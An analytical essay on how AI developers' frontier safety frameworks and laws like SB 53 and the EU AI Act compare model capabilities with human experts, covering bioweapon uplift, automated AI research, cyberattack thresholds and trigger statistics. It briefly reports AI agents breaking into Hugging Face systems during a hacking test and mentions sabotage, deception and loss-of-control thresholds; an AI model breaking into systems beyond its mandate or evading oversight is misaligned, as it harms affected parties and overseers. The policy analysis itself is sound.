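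As with any uplift standard, a model can reach these thresholds while every specialist still outperforms it. But the tests often do not measure uplift directly. Anthropic treats a model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test as notable once it reaches the experts' average of 22.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 47 percent, according to its system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's testing. That is more than twice the experts' average, but it does not show how much a beginner could achieve with the model's help.

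Uplift also depends on what people could already do. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Google uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. A fixed baseline matters because small improvements compound. If each of ten successive models raised a beginner's chance of success by 10% over the previous model, each increase would look small, but together they would multiply the chance by about 2.6 (1.1^10).

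Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons involves much more skilled people. It applies if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require recruiting "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". A footnote gives hundreds as an example of "a small number". The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes. The weapon would have to be capable of causing harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

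That footnote makes the threshold much closer to a percentile standard than a best-individual one. Suppose 300 people have the necessary expertise. They would be the top 1 percent of a field of 30,000 scientists, or the top 0.1 percent of a field of 300,000. The model has to replace only one of them, who could be the 300th best. If skill in the smaller field follows a bell curve, the best scientist is about 1.7 standard deviations above the 300th.

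This wording dates from version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026. The threshold previously covered any model that could significantly help threat actors create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic said it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In Anthropic's view, a shortage of expertise is currently the main barrier to novel weapons, so the new wording concerns whether a model removes that barrier. The system card for Opus 4.8 calls the change a clarification and states that Anthropic's earlier arguments for why a model had not crossed the threshold would still apply.

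Critics disagreed. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to cross and says the change weakens the policy. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also concludes that Anthropic raised the threshold.

The critics appear to be right about the wording. A model that can replace a world-leading specialist helps a team significantly, so it would cross both versions. A model that halves the time needed by a team that already has such a specialist could cross the old version but not the new one. Anthropic acknowledges uncertainty in its system card about this kind of help, where a model speeds up weapons development by people who already have the expertise. The change is a clarification only if Anthropic had always read "significantly help" to mean replacing the missing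 specialist.

Mowshowitz also doubts that the need for the specialist is the only barrier that matters. A well-funded state programme might succeed with a group of second-tier virologists, and a model could help them in many ways without replacing anyone. Mowshowitz returned to the point in August in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objecting that the threshold now excludes other ways AI could help.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology covers some of what Anthropic's revision left out. A model reaches the threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, so the threshold can apply even when the team already has the expertise. A model also reaches it if, when connected to suitable equipment, the model can engineer or synthesise a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

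Anthropic uses both a percentile and a best performer in one of its tests for novel weapons. The company Dyno Therapeutics had asked 57 people from the "leading edge" of the US job market in machine learning and biology to predict how well RNA sequences would work and to design better ones. Anthropic set one benchmark at the 75th percentile of these people and another at the top performer. Opus 4.8 scored above the 90th percentile for prediction but below the 75th for design.

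A model that beat the top performer would not automatically cross the threshold, because Anthropic regards the test as an early indicator of a skill that is necessary but not sufficient. On average, the best of 57 randomly chosen people is also only at about the 98th percentile.

### AI that does AI research

The comparisons for AI research range from one engineer to a company's whole research staff. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. This standard measures uplift, so a model could meet it without matching a mid-career engineer at every task, if it was useful enough at the tasks researchers gave it.

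Anthropic sets a far higher threshold, which applies if its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The models would have to match even its best researchers, unless using more AI systems could make up the difference. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model was "not close to substituting" for its researchers.

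Until early 2026, Anthropic used a lower comparator, the entry-level AI researcher. In March 2025 it introduced a threshold for models that could fully automate such a researcher's work. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy, took effect two weeks later. The current text contains no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

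At the entry level, Anthropic had mainly worried that an AI might sabotage the company from within. A separate threshold now covers that risk, and it does not involve a comparison with human skill. It describes AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for pursuing goals and deceiving people.

A model meets Google's automation threshold if it could take over everything done by "any team of researchers at Google" that works on making AI more capable, at roughly the same cost. "Any team" could mean whichever team one picks, so that the model has to be able to replace even the strongest, or it could mean at least one team, so that replacing the weakest or most routine is enough. The first reading seems more natural, because Google associates this threshold with AI systems that could improve very rapidly. Google's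 cost condition is stricter than Anthropic's, so a model that did all the work at three times the cost could cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is the only one in the three frameworks that uses the word "superhuman". A model meets the threshold if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but OpenAI does not specify which scientists the model must outperform. In the strict sense, "superhuman" means better than the best research scientist alive. If it only means better than a typical scientist, a model could meet the threshold months or even years earlier.

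All three companies also have a threshold based on the speed of AI progress.

| Company | Required speed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | The expected rate and the fastest extended rate without significant AI contributions |
| OpenAI | Five times as fast for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Google | "Substantially" faster, as a result of using the model | Historical rates |

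These thresholds compare research that uses AI with research done mostly by people. The difference between twofold and fivefold is larger than it looks. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency gains together amount to a ninefold increase in a normal year. Twice the normal progress would be 9 × 9, or an 81-fold increase in one year, and five times would be 9^5, or about 59,000-fold.

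Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy clarified that the threshold for this measure would not be crossed if AI doubled the speed of research while other obstacles halved it. Overall progress would stay at its normal pace, and that trend might continue. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of a runaway process, and admits that this has been hard to define.

A company can usually confirm such a speed-up only after it has begun, so OpenAI calls its speed criterion a "lagging indicator" and the superhuman research scientist a "leading indicator". Anthropic's criterion can be met by a speed-up that the company expects or one it has observed, while Google's applies only once somebody has used the model to accelerate AI development.

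### Cyberattacks and the Astra decision

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity lists tasks instead of people. A model meets it if it can do either of two things:

- Find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working attacks that use them, without human intervention.
- Devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

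OpenAI therefore did not need to rank Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, against human hackers. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

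OpenAI was already dealing with a separate incident in which its AI agents, during a hacking test, had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold longer, until 28 August. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

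On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, which no earlier model had met. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

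OpenAI also had experts assess Astra's ability to attack real software. The model built an attack that started with a web page, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. OpenAI compared these results with an earlier model's and with the wording of the threshold, but reported no human score.

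The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this complied with the framework in August depends on whether the controls already met the Critical standard and whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the level. By September, OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient for release, but planned to limit the most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers at first.

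OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework to better reflect the capabilities of future models. In November it published safeguards for research, internal use and external release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

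A threshold based on tasks can still move, though not as freely. Software makers are fixing flaws that AI finds, including the two that Astra used, so a "hardened" system in 2027 may be much harder to break into than one in 2025. The same wording would then require more skill, just as beating the world chess champion takes more skill when champions improve. The words "many" and "hardened" also leave room for judgement.

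A model reaches Google's cyber uplift threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google does not specify who receives the help, so helping either a beginner or an elite team could count. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, which Mowshowitz criticised in both reviews.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of how well they perform compared with people. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident, of certain kinds, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

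One of those kinds is an incident in which a model gives "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law does not define "expert", so a recent PhD graduate and one of the world-leading specialists Anthropic refers to could both qualify, although the second standard is far higher.

SB 53 also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a similar comparison in its definition of loss of control. This comparison involves no skill level, because theft is a crime regardless of the thief's skill.

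The law lets developers set their own capability thresholds. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess these thresholds, and California can fine them for not following it. The human comparison a company chooses can therefore become legally binding. But Anthropic handles these requirements in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI published its governance framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European rules. The thresholds in the companies' main policies may therefore not be the ones a state can enforce.

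The European Union's AI Act compares AI mainly with other AI. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The capability standard rises whenever the leading models improve, even if no model outperforms any particular group of people.

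Companies can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its standard for weapons and cyberattacks is uplift, meaning that AI significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the harm they can do. Companies that sign the code must define measurable levels of risk for their models, but they can choose which people to compare the models with, or make no such comparison.

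The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, defines superintelligence, which SB 53 and the AI Act do not. Its definition includes AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, operate autonomously for long periods, and potentially change itself in ways that evade human control. The bill does not specify which humans, so a system that only matches an average person could count as superintelligent, though Bostrom had a far higher level in mind.

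### The comparators side by side

| Text | Risk | Comparator | Type of standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known weapons | People with basic technical training | Uplift |
| Anthropic | Novel weapons | One of perhaps hundreds of leading specialists | Uplift that replaces an expert |
| Anthropic | Sabotage by AI | None | Description of abilities and access |
| Anthropic | Automated AI research | Its whole research staff, or progress without AI | Group, or speed of progress |
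| OpenAI | Known weapons (High) | Novices with the tools of 2021 | Uplift |
| OpenAI | Novel weapons (Critical) | Experts, or none if the AI works alone | Uplift, or task |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks (High and Critical) | None | Task |
| OpenAI | AI research (High) | A mid-career engineer assisting each researcher | Uplift |
| OpenAI | AI research (Critical) | An unspecified research scientist, or progress in 2024 | Possibly best-individual, or speed of progress |
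| Google | Weapons (two levels) | Low to medium resourced actors without generative AI | Uplift |
| Google | Cyberattacks | Unspecified attackers without generative AI | Uplift |
| Google | Manipulation | None | Effect on beliefs and behaviour |
| Google | Loss of control | None | Description of abilities |
| Google | AI research (two levels) | Historical progress, or any Google research team | Speed of progress, or group |
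| SB 53 | Weapons | An unspecified expert | Expert-level assistance |
| SB 53 | Crimes by AI | A person who does the same thing | Legal, with no skill level |
| EU AI Act | General capability | The most advanced AI models | Comparison with other AI |
| EU Code of Practice | Weapons and cyberattacks | Malicious actors without the AI's help | Uplift |

The three company frameworks contain 17 thresholds, including the two lower "tracked" levels that Google DeepMind added in April 2026. None of the 17 refers to a champion or a numerical percentile, and neither do SB 53, the EU's AI Act or its Code of Practice. OpenAI's superhuman research scientist comes closest to a champion, and Anthropic's group of perhaps hundreds of specialists comes closest to a percentile. Eight of the 17 thresholds depend at least partly on uplift, so even a precise ranking of a model against every human expert might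 not show whether it had crossed those eight.

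## Which standard fits which risk

A human comparison is useful in a safety rule only if it marks about the skill level at which an AI becomes dangerous. In a field of 100,000 specialists whose skill followed a bell curve, 1,000 would be above the 99th percentile, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. The best specialist would typically be about 4.3 standard deviations above the average. A rule tied to the best specialist would therefore set its threshold nearly two standard deviations higher than a rule set at the 99th percentile.

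### More people able to do a known harm

Suppose that causing a certain harm takes the skill of a specialist at the 99th percentile, which about 1,000 people have today. If one person in a million wants to cause the harm, the chance that any of those 1,000 does is about 0.1 percent. If a company then releases an AI with that skill to 10 million users, about ten of them will want to cause the harm, and the AI will give all ten the skill. A trigger set at the level of the best specialist would not take effect, because 1,000 people would still outperform the AI.

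The example exaggerates the danger, since an attacker also needs materials, money and practical experience, and the AI may refuse to help. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) criticised AI companies for mostly asking whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that was, and warned that ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too strict. Ranking the AI against specialists doesn't measure how many people are willing to attack or how much the AI helps them, and the likelihood of harm in the example depends on both.

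A percentile trigger works better here, but only at the right percentile. If the harm took no more than an average specialist's skill, 50,000 people could already cause it, and an AI could spread that skill long before it reached the 99th percentile. To pick the percentile, a regulator has to know how much skill the harm requires, and a regulator who knows that can instead base the threshold on how much the AI raises a beginner's chance of causing the harm. This is the main argument for an uplift threshold, which Anthropic and OpenAI already use for known weapons. An uplift threshold also covers an AI that only gets beginners past the one step where they usually fail.

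Koessler and colleagues suggest using an acceptable level of risk to help set capability thresholds. If ten groups a year attempt a given harm and society accepts at most one success in 1,000 years, each group's chance of success can be no higher than 1 in 10,000. The threshold is the point at which an AI would raise the chance above that. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the company does not explicitly connect its capability thresholds to that definition. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, so they would use them to inform thresholds but not to determine them.

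### Harms that no person can yet cause

Other harms require more skill than even the best specialist has. If one of them requires skill six standard deviations above the average, and AI improves by one standard deviation a year, a trigger at the 99th percentile takes effect 3.7 years before AI can cause the harm, compared with 1.7 years for a trigger tied to the best specialist.

The percentile trigger gives more warning, but it does not show whether the danger is years or weeks away, because the AI is above the 99th percentile throughout those 3.7 years. Using the 99.9th percentile instead only postpones the problem, because no percentile can distinguish between two systems that both outperform everyone.

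The case for the best-individual standard is stronger for this risk than for the spread of known harms. The world already has some experience of what one person with the best specialist's skill can do. That experience is no longer reassuring once an AI is better than all such people. But it covers only a few people at that level, and a company can run thousands of copies of an AI.

An AI might also cause a new harm without outperforming the best person in any field. Suppose the harm requires skill in three fields, and 100,000 people have trained in all three. If the three skills are unrelated, one person in a million is above the 99th percentile in all of them, so there is about a 90 percent chance that none of the 100,000 is. An AI at the 99th percentile in each field would then have a combination of skills that nobody has, even though 1,000 of these people would outperform it in each field.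 Real skills tend to be correlated, so a few people might match the AI, but comparing it with the best person in each field separately would still not reveal the danger.

Naming the task avoids this problem, as OpenAI does for the most serious cyberattacks. But somebody then has to think of the harm before it becomes possible, and evaluators often cannot test it directly. For example, nobody could responsibly build a new pathogen to find out whether a model's design works. Evaluators instead have to test the skills needed to cause the harm, which may again mean comparing the model with the best experts.

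### Cheap repetition of skilled work

Both human standards usually compare one attempt by an AI with one attempt by a person. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the best person succeeds 60 percent of the time and an AI succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the AI is more likely to succeed at least once in k attempts than the person is in one when (1 − p)^k is below 0.4.

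| AI's chance per attempt | Attempts needed to beat one attempt by the best person |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 |
| 5% | 18 |
| 1% | 92 |
| 0.1% | 916 |

The best person can also try again, so the comparison depends on what each attempt costs. The average cost of a success is the price of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. If an AI attempt costs $10 and has a 1 percent chance of success, each success costs $1,000 on average. An expert who charges $2,000 per attempt and succeeds 60 percent of the time costs about $3,333 per success. The AI therefore costs less than a third as much per success, even though the expert is 60 times as likely to succeed on any one attempt.

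This calculation is too optimistic if the AI keeps failing at the same things. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined repeated attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, at problems from the MATH mathematics test. On average, the model solved a problem 27 percent of the time. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten attempts at each would solve 96 percent of them. The measured rates for individual problems imply only 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model would have helped less than if its failures were unrelated to the first model's, because it tended to struggle with the same problems (a correlation of 0.80).

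The formula also assumes a reliable way to recognise success. In practice a check may accept some wrong answers. If it accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, and the system submits a random accepted answer, Iyengar shows that its success rate on a given problem cannot exceed

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

even with unlimited attempts. With a check that accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in 20, a system with a 20 percent chance per attempt can reach 83 percent. A system with a 5 percent chance can reach only 51 percent, and one with a 1 percent chance only 17 percent. The 5 percent system needs 18 attempts to beat the best person's 60 percent when the check is perfect. With this imperfect check, it never does.

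With no check, the system has to submit one of its answers blindly, and its chance of being right stays at p. It can do better by submitting its most common answer, but not always by much. Iyengar reports that the accuracy of this voting method stayed near 43 percent on MATH, although at least one attempt was right on 98 percent of the problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) also found that voting and automatic scoring stopped improving before 100 attempts.

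Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, conclude that when the checks on answers are imperfect, a weak model cannot match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model, however many attempts the weak model makes. They also found that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

Repeated attempts can make up for a lack of skill much better in hacking and formal mathematics, where success is easy to recognise, than in designing a new weapon or choosing a research direction.

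Recent cyberattacks fit this pattern. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers gained speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost, partly from cheap open models, but they exploited no new kind of weakness, and their tools offered nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. Earlier that month the agency's head, Richard Horne, had given the same explanation for an expected rise in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He thought the main danger was that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on an enormous scale.

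For this kind of harm, a threshold that specifies a task and a price would be more suitable than either human standard. An example is breaking into a typical small company's network for less than $100. This threshold would account for repeated attempts, because the price would include the failed ones.

### AI research that speeds itself up

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires a machine that is better than the best human designers. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, instead models the whole research process, including its human researchers. Burtsev defines the ratio

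R = (effect of better AI on later research × share of that effect that survives in practice) / rate at which progress gets harder

When R is above 1, an improvement leads to larger improvements in later generations of AI. When R is below 1, its effect fades.

For example, suppose a given gain in AI capability makes later research about 30 percent more productive, while progress gets about 20 percent harder. If slow human review of the AI's work wastes half of that productivity gain, R is 0.3 × 0.5/0.2, or 0.75. If the company speeds up review and loses only a fifth of the gain, R rises to 1.2, which crosses the threshold even though the AI and its rank among human researchers have not changed.

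Burtsev's model also implies that R can exceed 1 before anybody notices faster progress, and that progress can be fast while R is below 1. Several companies that learn from each other can push R above 1 together even if none would alone, so a test of one company's AI could miss it. These results are theoretical, and Burtsev notes that existing evaluations do not yet measure how much a better AI speeds up the development of the next one. Neither human standard marks the point at which research starts to speed itself up, but an AI's ranking is still relevant because one with better judgement than the best researchers would probably have a larger effect on later research.

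AI can also take over much of the work of research before it could replace the researchers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that by August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work and was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent. The paper also points out that rules tied to public release do not cover this risk, since a company can use a model in its own research without releasing it.

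In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measuring automation more directly. Companies would track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, how much of the research budget goes to capital such as computers instead of salaries, and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. They could also run trials that compare people with AI. Chan and colleagues consider none of these measures sufficient alone. A company might cut its research staff to save money, but a falling headcount together with faster progress would be much harder to explain without automation. Anybody can watch a match against a champion, but regulators would depend on companies for most of the data on these measures.

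### What evaluators can agree on

A threshold should also be specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed it, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends.

A long series of wins in a champion test would be hard for a company to explain away, because the opponent is known and the contest is public. But the test only works in fields that have a champion, which virology and hacking don't. The result also comes late, after the AI has passed everyone except the champion.

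A percentile test gives an earlier warning, but evaluators can disagree about which people to count. In the imaginary field, the threshold is the level of the 1,000th-best specialist. A regulator might also count 900,000 technicians, all less skilled than the top 10,000 specialists. The top 1 percent would then be 10,000 people, and the threshold would drop to the level of the 10,000th-best specialist. A company might argue for counting only the 10,000 leading specialists, which would raise the threshold to the level of the 100th best. The regulator's and company's thresholds are 1.8 standard deviations apart. If AI improves by one standard deviation a year, choosing one over the other moves the trigger by almost two years. The choice doesn't affect a best-human test, because the best specialist is the same person in all three groups.

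Measuring uplift avoids this dispute but is slow and expensive. If beginners succeed at a task 5 percent of the time without an AI and 15 percent with it, a trial needs about 140 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The company may have a newer model by the time the trial ends. Researchers also cannot ask beginners to make a real weapon, so they have to use harmless substitutes, and experts may disagree about how closely these resemble the real task.

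Testing a model on a named task requires no human participants, and if the task is worded precisely, the result is a clear pass or fail. But a pass shows only that the model already has the capability, so a company that relies on this test alone may have no time left to prepare.

### The cost of triggering too early or too late

No test measures capability perfectly, so a company or regulator has to decide how sure it needs to be before it requires safeguards. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the standard rule for approving a manufacturing process that might fail, and the same reasoning applies to releasing a model. If the model is dangerous with probability q, releasing it without safeguards has an expected cost of q times the cost of acting too late. Requiring safeguards has an expected cost of 1 − q times the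 cost of acting too early. The first is larger when

q > cost of acting too early / (cost of acting too early + cost of acting too late)

If adding safeguards too early is as harmful as adding them too late, they are worthwhile once the model is more likely than not to be dangerous. If adding them too late is 99 times as harmful, they are worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 1 percent.

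Because of this, even someone who thinks that only an AI as good as the best person is dangerous may have good reason to set the trigger at a percentile. Suppose an AI becomes dangerous only when it matches the best of the 100,000 specialists, and the test's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation half as large as that of human skill. With no other information about the AI, the probability that it has reached the dangerous level passes 1 percent when its measured score is 1.16 human standard deviations below that level, at about the 99.9th percentile. If the test's errors were about two-thirds larger, the probability would pass 1 percent at the 99th percentile.

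Koessler and colleagues also support a margin of safety, and would make it larger for more severe and irreversible harms. Some regulators are even stricter about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear regulator, for example, sets the yearly probability limit for an accident that kills 100 people at a hundredth of the limit for one that kills ten.

A wide margin can also lead to unnecessary safeguards, which delay useful products, take up staff and computing power, and can make companies less candid. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this loss of candor as one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in 2026. Under the old policy, crossing a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. If the people who judge the test also bear the burden of an early trigger,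 the trigger may take effect late.

Companies may also weaken a threshold they decide is too cautious. Anthropic originally required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and operate on their own. In October 2024 it concluded that models at that level did not need those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that only triggers further testing and faster preparation. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer from its testing method, because the science of evaluation was not yet advanced enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

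Even a company that wants to act on time may learn too late that a model has crossed a threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model tests that can miss a dangerous capability but never report one that is absent. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the probability of having detected the crossing is

1 − e^(−sd)

where s is the sensitivity of the tests and d is how far the model is past the threshold. At the moment of crossing, d is zero, and so is the probability of detection. With a sensitivity of 2 per standard deviation of human skill, the tests would detect the crossing in 63 percent of cases by the time the model was half a standard deviation past the threshold, and in 86 percent by one standard deviation. Above a test's ceiling the sensitivity is zero, so the test can never detect a crossing there.

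### Combining triggers

A single trigger cannot easily both give an early warning and justify the strictest safeguards, so it makes sense to use several. Koessler and colleagues would first select models for closer examination by the computing power used to train them, then use capability thresholds as the main trigger for stronger safeguards.

They also describe how other industries combine two limits. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, operators have to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. For AI, a percentile could serve as the lower limit, and a model that reached it would need more testing, closer monitoring and preparation. A named task could serve as the upper limit, and the company could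 not release a model that reached it, or could not continue developing it, without the strictest safeguards.

The lower limit has to leave enough time to prepare. In the imaginary field, the test is so noisy that safeguards are already needed at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the average. If the safeguards take a year to build and AI improves by one standard deviation a year, preparation has to start at 2.1 standard deviations, or about the 98th percentile. If AI improves twice as fast, preparation has to start at about the 86th. A percentile that gives enough warning today may therefore give too little later, and AI's recent rate of improvement in programming contests suggests that regulators should review the limit often.

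They also have to decide whether one positive result is enough. If two independent tests each miss a dangerous model 20 percent of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10 percent of the time, acting when either is positive reduces misses to 4 percent but raises false alarms to 19 percent. Acting only when both are positive reduces false alarms to 1 percent but raises misses to 36 percent. Acting on a single positive result suits measures that take little effort, such as further testing. It also suits the strictest safeguards if acting too late would be far worse than acting too early.

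Bova and colleagues recommend a balance between tests for the most severe capabilities and tests close to what current models can do. Tests near current ability track progress steadily, while tests for severe capabilities limit the delay before a company discovers that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. This supports having two limits, though the lower one need not be a human percentile. A two-stage scheme for the four risks might look like this.

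| Risk | Early warning | Trigger for the strictest safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| More people able to do a known harm | The AI matches the least skilled specialists who can do it | Large uplift for beginners on substitute tasks |
| Harms no person can yet cause | The AI passes a high percentile in every field the harm requires | A named task, or the closest safe substitute |
| Cheap repetition of skilled work | The cost per success falls quickly on practice targets | A named attack below a set price |
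| AI research that speeds itself up | AI leads a growing share of the research | Evidence that each generation of AI speeds up the next by more than progress gets harder |

A human percentile is a useful early warning for the first two risks, where the danger depends on how skilled a single system is. For the other two, the danger may grow because attempts become cheaper or a company reorganises its research, even if the AI's rank barely changes.
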